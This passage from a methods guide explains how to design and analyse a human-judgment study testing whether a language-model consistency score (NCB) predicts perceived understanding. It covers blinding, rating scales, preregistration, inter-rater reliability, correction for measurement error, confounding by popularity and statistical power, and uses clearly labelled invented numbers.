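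Even human ratings may not reflect how well someone understands a fact, so the experiment needs some respondents whose level of understanding the researcher already knows. The worked design takes 20 of the how and why facts and collects separate packets about each one from a specialist, a student who has covered the topic, and a person who has spent an hour memorising the answer and the neighbour facts without seeing any explanation.

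This adds 60 packets. Each packet gets five ratings, so every judge reads six more, for a total of 36. The judges should rate the specialists' understanding clearly above that of the people who memorised the facts. If they do not, their ratings cannot be used to test NCB, whether or not the ratings agree with it.

The people who memorised the facts should do well on the neighbour questions. If they do, and judges still rate their understanding as low, then good neighbour answers aren't enough to convince people that someone understands. The researcher could then check whether judges treat the model's high-NCB answers the same way.

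A researcher cannot calculate an exact NCB for a person, because someone asked the same question ten times will remember their earlier answers. If the researcher asks each question once, a single mistake reduces the geometric mean to 0. The share of neighbour questions answered correctly is a better measure for people, and the researcher can calculate it for the model as well.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, recommends reporting the number of human participants, how they were recruited, the test conditions and any differences from the model's test. One difference is unavoidable here, because the model starts a new conversation for the application question, while a person still remembers the explanation they have just written. Participants should answer under supervision, since a memoriser with a phone could look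 up the explanation.

### Hiding who answered

Judges should not know whether a packet came from a person or the model, because their general beliefs about AI could affect the ratings. The researcher can avoid deceiving them by saying that the set contains both.

The text may still reveal whether a person or a model wrote it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, more than 3,800 people read short stories about topics such as deception or irony, each followed by one answer from a person and one from a GPT model. Some participants had to pick out the model's answer and others the person's. They did fairly well with GPT-4, largely because its answers were longer. They found the task harder with GPT-5 but still beat chance. Their average score when looking for the person's answer corresponds to roughly 55% to 58% correct, depending on how the researchers scaled the score.

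The text contained much more information about its source than the readers used. A simple classifier based on features such as length, typos and punctuation identified the source correctly 92.5% of the time for GPT-5. Participants who often used chatbots were better at picking out GPT-5's answers. Some judges will probably notice these cues too, especially if they are frequent users.

The researcher could disguise the model by telling it to write like a person. In the conversations that Hager and colleagues used, human questioners identified the person 68.5% of the time when the language model had no assigned personality, but only 39.9% when it played a college student. However, the instruction might change what the model says about the fact, and its NCB score comes from answers given without that instruction.

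Editing the answers afterwards is safer. In the worked design, an editor who doesn't know the NCB scores corrects the spelling and standardises the punctuation in every packet. The model and the human respondents have the same limit of 60 to 80 words per explanation, which also reduces the advantage judges tend to give longer text. A subject expert then compares a sample of the packets with the originals, since an editor could easily repair a confused sentence accidentally.

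After each judge has finished rating, the researcher can check the blinding by showing them three of the model's packets and three human ones again and asking whether a person or the model wrote each one. Asking earlier would encourage judges to look for clues while they rate. If judges are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and the researcher should check whether the packets they attributed to the model also received lower ratings.

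### Wording the question

In the worked design, judges rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7. For the boiling water item, the statements are:

- The respondent knows that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.
- The respondent understands why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.
- The respondent is repeating something they have read or heard.

For a bare fact, the second statement would say "understands that". A single scale for understanding would be quicker, but it could not show whether judges were rating knowledge instead. The second and third statements can both be true, because someone can repeat a textbook sentence and also understand it.

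Judges who see all three statements together may give similar ratings to the first two without much thought. Asking each judge about only one statement, as in the Mercury experiment, would avoid this but require three times as many judges. Varying the order of the statements between judges is an alternative that needs fewer judges. The memorised packets provide a check on the wording, because judges should rate them high for knowledge and lower for understanding. If the two ratings are the same, the wording has not led judges to distinguish knowledge from understanding.

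Experimenters could instruct the judges to use the word "understanding" as they would about a student or colleague, without defining it. A definition such as "connects the fact with related facts" may make the judges agree more, but it would build NCB's own assumption into the ratings. Leaving the word undefined allows more disagreement, but some of that disagreement is real and the experiment should record it.

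The main alternative to rating on a scale is to have judges choose between two respondents. This avoids the problem that one judge's 5 may mean the same as another's 3. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing LLM judges, people read two responses to the same instruction, chose A, B or a tie on criteria such as truthfulness and relevance, and wrote a reason for each choice.

Asking judges which of two respondents understands better works best when both respondents are answering about the same fact. NCB mainly ranks facts within one model, and it would be odd to ask whether one respondent understands boiling water better than another understands a railroad. But two models can have very different NCB scores for the same fact, and a good follow-up experiment would ask judges which model understands it better. This would hold the fact's difficulty and fame constant, although one model may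 still have seen it more often in training.

Written reasons are useful in either format because they can reveal that a judge is responding to style. Zhao and colleagues found a closer match between stated reasons and the features that predicted choices in people than in GPT-5. Asking judges for a sentence on every sixth packet would give 300 reasons per group without adding much time.

### Running the study

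Judges should first rate a few practice packets that are not among the 300. The *PRIMEAPE* annotators completed five training examples to learn the task, the guidelines and the interface. Comprehension questions should then test whether judges understood the instructions and what the respondent said, not whether they gave the "right" rating, because excluding people for their ratings would leave only those who share the researcher's idea of understanding.

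A small pilot, with about ten judges and 20 further packets, can catch several mistakes. If nearly every packet gets a 6 or 7, the questions are too easy to reveal differences between the facts. If judges disagree as much about specialists and memorisers as about the model, the packets may not contain enough evidence. The pilot also shows how long each packet takes and gives an estimate of how much ratings vary, which the researcher needs to confirm the sample size.

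The researcher should then preregister the study, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting the main data. Chen and colleagues did this for their first study of the mental capacities people attribute to language models. They used a power analysis to set a minimum of 90 participants per group and fixed their exclusion rules in advance. They excluded 19 of 489 people for rushing through the survey or failing an attention check that asked which of four capacities had appeared in the survey.

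A plan for the NCB experiment should list the 300 items with their scores, the exclusion rules and the result that would count against the claim. It should also specify one main comparison, for example the experts' ratings of "understands". Three scales and two groups of judges give six possible main results, and a researcher who chose among them after seeing them could easily find one that looked favourable.

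Pay should reflect how long the work takes. For *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), the researchers did the rating task themselves for six hours and used their speed to set a rate of 50 cents per example, which they expected to come to at least the minimum wage. Researchers who designed a task will probably do it faster than new judges, so times from the pilot are a better guide. At three minutes per packet and the $15 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, the 36 packets would cost $27 per judge, or $1,350 for 50 lay judges before platform fees, and experts would cost more.

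An ethics board should review the study before it begins. The human respondents need to consent to strangers judging their answers, and their names should not appear on the packets. Consent and anonymity matter most for the people who memorised the facts, because judges are expected to give them low ratings.

Published evaluations often leave out details that readers need to assess their design. Of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, only 29% gave information about pay, 11% mentioned whether an ethics board had considered the work, and 6% described filtering out poor-quality data. Across the 2,667 annotation tasks that Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined, researchers described the judges' expertise for 86.5% but their training for only 18.7%. Studies that evaluated models gave less detail than studies that built datasets. These figures measure reporting, so some researchers may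 have trained and paid their judges properly without saying so.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that researchers always report how they recruited and trained their judges; the judges' expertise, language proficiency and pay; the number of items and judges; the quality checks; and the full instructions. For the NCB experiment, the researcher should also publish the packets and the individual ratings. Another team could then show the same packets to new judges in a few years to find out whether people's standards have changed.

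## Analysing the ratings and reading the result

The raw correlation between NCB and the judges' ratings can be wrong in either direction. Noise in the scores or the ratings usually makes it too small, and popularity can make it too large. To see how much this matters, suppose a researcher draws 300 facts at random from those OLMo2 always gets right, instead of using the crossed sample. Five experts rate the model's understanding of each fact from 1 to 7. All the numbers in this table are invented:

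| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Reliability of a single judge's rating | 0.23 |
| Reliability of NCB | 0.80 |
| Correlation between NCB and the average rating | 0.35 |
| Correlation between NCB and popularity | 0.50 |
| Correlation between the average rating and popularity | 0.45 |

### Agreement among the judges

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the packets. *Intraclass correlations* (1979), the classic guide by Shrout and Fleiss, covers six forms of it, and a researcher could pick the most flattering one. The choice matters because different coefficients can make agreement in the same dataset look anything from poor to almost perfect, according to *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark.

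They recommend treating judges as a sample from a larger pool. That suits this experiment, because the claim is about experts in general and not these particular 50. For the average of $k$ judges, the coefficient is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{packet}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{packet}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}})/k}$$

Suppose the ratings have a total variance of 2.00. Differences between packets account for 0.46, differences in how lenient the judges are for 0.30, and everything else, such as one judge's odd reaction to one packet, for 1.24. The reliability of a single rating is then 0.46/2.00, or 0.23. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average directly from that figure:

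$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \times \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}_1}$$

With five judges the reliability is 0.60, and with ten it is 0.75. Reaching 0.80 would take about 14 judges per packet.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest also computing a version of the coefficient that leaves out leniency. If it is clearly higher, some judges are systematically more generous than others. Here it would be 0.27 instead of 0.23. Each judge in the worked design rates only a tenth of the packets, so a packet can rank highly because its judges were generous. Leniency wouldn't affect the ranking if the same five judges rated every packet. For incomplete designs like the worked one, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark, in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, prefer a random-effects model fitted by maximum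 likelihood, which estimates the packet and judge effects together from the available ratings.

The researcher should calculate reliability from the model's packets alone. Adding the packets from specialists and memorisers would increase the variance between packets. If the variance doubled to 0.92, single-judge reliability would rise to 0.37, even though the judges were no less noisy.

Krippendorff's alpha approaches agreement from the other side, by comparing how much judges disagree with how much they would disagree by chance. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

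$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judges might as well have rated at random. In one of his examples, two observers give the same yes-or-no label to six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095, because most of the labels are the same and chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement.

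For ratings on a scale, disagreement can be measured as the squared difference between two ratings. In the invented data, this averages 3.08 between two judges of the same packet and 4.00 between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha is therefore 1 − 3.08/4.00, or 0.23, the same as the single-judge intraclass correlation. Alpha also works with missing ratings and other kinds of scale, but its value depends on the kind of scale. For one small set of ratings, Krippendorff gets 0.743 if the numbers are only labels, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if the distances between them matter.

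Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff's advice that researchers customarily require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest acceptable value even for tentative conclusions. The alpha for the invented ratings is far below both thresholds, but it describes single ratings, whereas the main analysis uses averages of five. *Assessing mentalization in practice*, a study of how consistently raters score therapy sessions, quotes bands that class the intraclass correlation of 0.23 for single ratings as poor and the 0.60 for averages of five as moderate. That study reports both single-judge and average figures, and the NCB experiment should do the same.

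An average reliability of 0.60 is high enough to look for a relation with NCB, but too low to say with much confidence which of two similar packets shows more understanding.

### Correcting for noise

Unreliable measures usually make a correlation look weaker. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, researchers repeatedly analysed only part of their data from cognitive tests, and the correlations between the tests tended to be lower when that part was less reliable. The effect can be large. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated two tests of people's ability to ignore distractions, with a realistic amount of noise, and observed a correlation of 0.33 when the true correlation was 0.78.

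Charles Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{0.35}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.60}} \approx 0.51$$

The square root is about 0.69, which is roughly the highest correlation the researcher could expect to observe even if NCB matched the judges' shared opinion perfectly.

The analysis also needs an estimate of NCB's reliability. One way to get it is to split each fact's neighbour questions into two halves and compute a score from each half. If the two scores correlated at 0.67, the Spearman-Brown formula would put the reliability of the full set at about 0.80. Asking the same questions again would probably give a higher figure, but it would miss the noise from the choice of questions.

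The corrected value is much less certain than it looks. With 300 facts, the 95% interval for the observed 0.35 runs from about 0.25 to 0.45. After correction it runs from 0.36 to 0.64, even if we treat both reliabilities as known exactly. When reliability is low, the correction can give impossible values. In another simulation by Rouder and colleagues, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1.

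Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* points out that measurement error can inflate a correlation as well as reduce it. Suppose the model misreads an ambiguous name, as may have happened with "Emma", in both the neighbour questions and the packet. This would lower both NCB and the rating, so the observed correlation would be too high, and the correction would raise it further.

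*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes a more basic objection, from a dispute about intelligence tests. Some researchers present the corrected figure as the correlation between the underlying constructs. Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied that this assumes the test measures its construct, which the correlation was supposed to help show. The same objection applies to the judges' ratings. If the judges all rate longer explanations higher, their ratings could be quite reliable, and 0.51 would partly be a correlation with length.

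The researcher should therefore report 0.35 as the main figure, because someone who uses NCB in practice will have the noisy score, and give 0.51 as a rough estimate of what better measurement might show. Neither figure accounts for popularity.

### Removing the effect of popularity

A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures are related among facts that are equally popular. It subtracts the part of the correlation that popularity can account for, then rescales what is left:

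$$r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{0.35 - 0.50 \times 0.45}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.50^2)(1 - 0.45^2)}} \approx 0.16$$

More than half of the original correlation is gone. The rest could still be due to popularity, because the formula removes popularity only as the researcher measured it.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings, which both rise on hot days. In their simulation of 120 days, the correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to about zero. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation was still 0.33 and statistically significant. This false result appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

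In the invented NCB data, if the popularity measure had a reliability of 0.80, controlling for true popularity would leave a partial correlation of only about 0.10. At a reliability of 0.64, the partial correlation would be zero. Xu and colleagues collected popularity ratings from 1 to 10 from a language model, and these could easily be that unreliable. Even counts from OLMo2's training data can miss documents that use another name for the same entity.

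Collecting more facts doesn't solve this problem. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a researcher would wrongly conclude that a measure adds something when the confound explains everything. The rate should be 5%. With 300 observations and correlations of 0.4, it was 9% when reliabilities were 0.80 and 19% when they were 0.40. With 3,000 observations, the rates rose to 16% and 48%, even though the correlations were weaker, at 0.3. A larger sample makes it easier to detect whatever part of the confound's effect the analysis failed to remove, which the researcher then wrongly attributes to the measure being tested.

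They recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly. They suggest repeating the analysis over a range of plausible reliabilities if the researcher has only one measure of popularity, because the researcher then has to assume how reliable it is. For NCB, the researcher could report whether the association still holds when the counts are assumed to have a reliability of 0.90, 0.80 or 0.70.

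The crossed sample avoids much of this difficulty because NCB and popularity are nearly unrelated in it. If the effects were the same as in the invented data, the raw correlation in a crossed sample would be only about 0.17, and adjusting for popularity would hardly change it. But crossing relies on the same popularity measure. A fact with high NCB and a low count may be better known than its count suggests, so some of the confound can remain.

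Controlling for popularity can also remove too much. If training on more text about a subject improves a model's understanding of it, some of the association between NCB and the ratings that this control removes reflects real understanding. A partial correlation of zero would mean that NCB doesn't help predict the ratings once popularity is known. The model might still understand famous facts better than obscure ones.

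### How many facts the study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80% power with the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of independent facts needed to detect a correlation $r$ is

$$n \approx 3 + \left(\frac{2.80}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2$$

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is close to $r$ itself when $r$ is small.

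| Correlation to detect | Facts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | About 62 |
| 0.16 | About 300 |
| 0.10 | About 780 |

A researcher who planned the study around the raw correlation of 0.35 would use only 62 facts. That sample would give only about a 24% chance of detecting the correlation of 0.16 that remains after adjusting for popularity.

The 300 facts in the worked design are therefore barely enough for the main comparison and too few for some of the others. Only 100 of them are how and why questions, the facts with the most to understand. With those alone, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.28 or more, so a null result would be little evidence against weaker ones.

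Adding judges would help detect the relation less than adding facts would. With ten judges per fact instead of five, the averages would be less noisy, so about 225 facts would be enough to detect the same underlying relation, but that would take 2,250 ratings instead of 1,500. More judges are worthwhile for estimating how strong the relation is, because noisy ratings bias that estimate downward and adding facts doesn't reduce the bias.

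These calculations assume that the facts are independent, which three facts about Isaac Newton would not be, because the model's training on Newton affects all of them. As a rough guide, if the facts come in groups of $g$ and those in a group correlate at $\rho$, the researcher needs $1 + (g-1)\rho$ times as many facts. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.3, 300 facts becomes 480. Using one fact per entity would be simpler.

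Adding models causes a similar problem. If OLMo2 and Qwen3 both answer the same 300 questions, the study has 600 packets, but each fact's fame and difficulty affect both packets about it. Models trained on similar text will also tend to answer the same questions correctly. The second model therefore adds some information, but less than 300 new facts would.

### Modelling the individual ratings

Instead of averaging the five ratings first, the researcher can analyse all 1,500 in a mixed-effects model. This is a regression that estimates the effects of measured variables, such as NCB, while allowing for variation between judges, items and models:

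$$R_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \text{NCB}_i + \beta_2 \text{Popularity}_i + \beta_3 \text{Difficulty}_i + \beta_4 \text{Length}_i + u_j + v_i + w_{m(i)} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$R_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s rating of item $i$. The term $u_j$ is the judge's leniency, $v_i$ covers anything else that makes the item's packet better or worse, $w_{m(i)}$ is the general level of the model that produced it, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining noise. If OLMo2 is the only model tested, $w_{m(i)}$ drops out. If several items share an entity or a fact, the researcher should add a term for the shared entity or fact.

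The main result is $\beta_1$. In the invented data, facts that are one standard deviation higher in NCB get ratings about 0.31 points higher on the seven-point scale. Adjusting for popularity reduces this to about 0.15 points. An ordinary regression would treat five ratings of one packet as ratings of five different facts, which would make the interval around the 0.15 estimate about a fifth too narrow.

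The effect of NCB may also vary between judges, since some might care more than others about the qualities that go with it. The researcher can allow for this by letting $\beta_1$ vary by judge. A version of the model that treats the ratings as ordered categories is also worth fitting, because the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 6 to 7.

Adjusting for answer length may remove part of the effect the study is looking for, because a model that understands a fact better may have more to say about it. The word limit keeps this problem small, but the researcher should report the result with and without this adjustment. The researcher should also measure question difficulty by something other than OLMo2's own performance, such as how many people or other models answer the question correctly.

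The researcher can use the same kind of model to test whether NCB tracks perceived understanding or only perceived knowledge, by estimating how much the effect of NCB differs between the judges' two ratings.

A more elaborate model cannot recover information that the ratings do not contain. Rouder and colleagues hoped that hierarchical models, which also separate noise from real differences, would reveal the true correlations between cognitive tests. The models' estimates were less biased than the raw correlations but too imprecise to establish the true ones. They concluded that the models' main benefit was representing the uncertainty more realistically.

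### Comparing NCB with simpler scores

NCB would be of little use if a simpler score predicted the ratings just as well. The obvious scores to compare it with are self-consistency and the plain average accuracy on the neighbour questions.

Self-consistency is 1 for every fact in the main sample, so the researcher can't test it there. A fair comparison needs a second sample in which self-consistency varies, for example from 0.5 to 1. NCB includes accuracy on the target question, so the analysis should enter only the neighbour part of NCB alongside self-consistency. Otherwise the two predictors would overlap by design.

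The plain average is harder for NCB to beat, because it uses the same neighbour answers. When the target accuracy is 1, the two scores differ only in how heavily they penalise weak neighbours. Suppose the ratings correlate at 0.33 with the plain average and at 0.35 with NCB, and the two scores correlate at 0.90 with each other. In a regression on 300 facts with both scores as predictors, NCB would be statistically significant and the plain average would not.

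The proper test of whether NCB is better compares the two scores directly. Here the difference is 0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.07, so the data don't show that either score is better. Concluding that NCB is better without this test would be what Westfall and Yarkoni call the "mine is better" argument. They found that its false-positive rate can typically rise to between 50% and 65% at some sample sizes.

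If both scores were significant, that wouldn't prove that they measure different things, because two noisy measures of the same property can each seem to add information that the other lacks. Westfall and Yarkoni found that this happens more than 65% of the time with reliabilities of 0.80, a correlation of 0.5 between the property and the outcome, and 300 observations.

A researcher who cares mainly about prediction can fit one model with NCB and another with the plain average on two-thirds of the facts, then see which better predicts the ratings for the remaining third. If neither is clearly better, the plain average is preferable because it is easier to explain and doesn't fall to 0 when the language model fails one neighbour question.

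### Ranking facts and ranking models

If the study includes several models, a single correlation across all items can mix the relation across facts within each model with the relation across the models' averages.

Suppose four models have average NCB scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and average ratings of 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, but NCB is unrelated to the ratings within each model. With typical variation between facts, the correlation across all items could still be about 0.26. With 300 items per model, that would look like strong evidence that NCB identifies the facts a model understands.

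To separate the two relations, the researcher can replace NCB in the regression with two terms:

$$\beta_W\,(\text{NCB}_i - \overline{\text{NCB}}_{m(i)}) + \beta_B\,\overline{\text{NCB}}_{m(i)}$$

$\overline{\text{NCB}}_{m(i)}$ is the average score of the model that produced item $i$. $\beta_W$ shows whether a model's higher-scoring facts get higher ratings than its other facts, which is the claim under test. In the example, $\beta_W$ would be zero. $\beta_B$ shows whether models with higher average scores get higher average ratings.

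Four models are far too few to estimate $\beta_B$. A correlation across four points has to reach 0.95 to be statistically significant. One outlying model could produce a correlation that high, as outlying systems did for translation metrics. Detecting even a strong correlation of 0.7 with 80% power would take about 14 independent models, and several sizes of Qwen2.5 would not count as independent.

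### Thresholds and outcomes

The researcher should decide what each result would mean before seeing the ratings. These thresholds would suit the worked design, though others could be just as reasonable:

- The average of five expert ratings must have a reliability of at least 0.50, and experts must rate the specialists' understanding clearly above the memorisers'.
- NCB adds to prediction if the 95% interval for its partial correlation with the experts' ratings of understanding is wholly above zero. This must also hold if the popularity counts have a reliability of only 0.80.
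- NCB adds little if the whole interval is below 0.15. In the invented data, an effect smaller than that would change ratings by less than about 0.14 points for each standard deviation of NCB.
- NCB predicts stability if high-NCB facts lose less accuracy than low-NCB facts under peer pressure, with an interval wholly above zero.

With 300 facts, the interval for a partial correlation extends about 0.11 on either side of the estimate. The researcher would therefore need an estimate of about 0.04 or lower to conclude that NCB adds little. A non-significant result alone does not show that the effect is negligible.

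The stress test checks the NCB scores. If the scores failed to predict even stability, the scores themselves or the choice of facts might be at fault. In Xu and colleagues' tests of OLMo2, the gap between the high and low groups under peer pressure was 9.6 points. With 150 facts in each group, a rough interval around that gap would extend about 10 points either side, so the researcher should run each fact many times to reduce the noise.

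The invented data would give the inconclusive result in the last row of the table. The partial correlation of 0.16 has an interval from about 0.05 to 0.27, which is above zero. But if the popularity counts have a reliability of 0.80, the estimate falls to about 0.10 and the interval, roughly −0.03 to 0.23, includes zero.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| NCB adds to prediction after adjusting for popularity, difficulty and length | Among these facts, NCB tracks the understanding that experts attribute to OLMo2 | Whether the experts are right, whether other models would give the same result, and whether a plain average would do as well |
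| NCB correlates with the ratings, but adds little after adjusting for popularity | NCB tells a user little about perceived understanding beyond how well known the fact is | Whether the model really does understand well-known facts better |
| NCB predicts stability but adds little to the prediction of ratings, even before adjusting for popularity | NCB is a measure of robustness, and users should not read it as a measure of perceived understanding | Whether different packets or judges would reveal a link |
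| The judges do not agree | No conclusion about NCB | Whether the packets contained too little evidence or the judges had different standards of understanding |
| The interval includes both zero and values above 0.15 | No conclusion yet | Whether a larger study with a better measure of popularity would find an effect |
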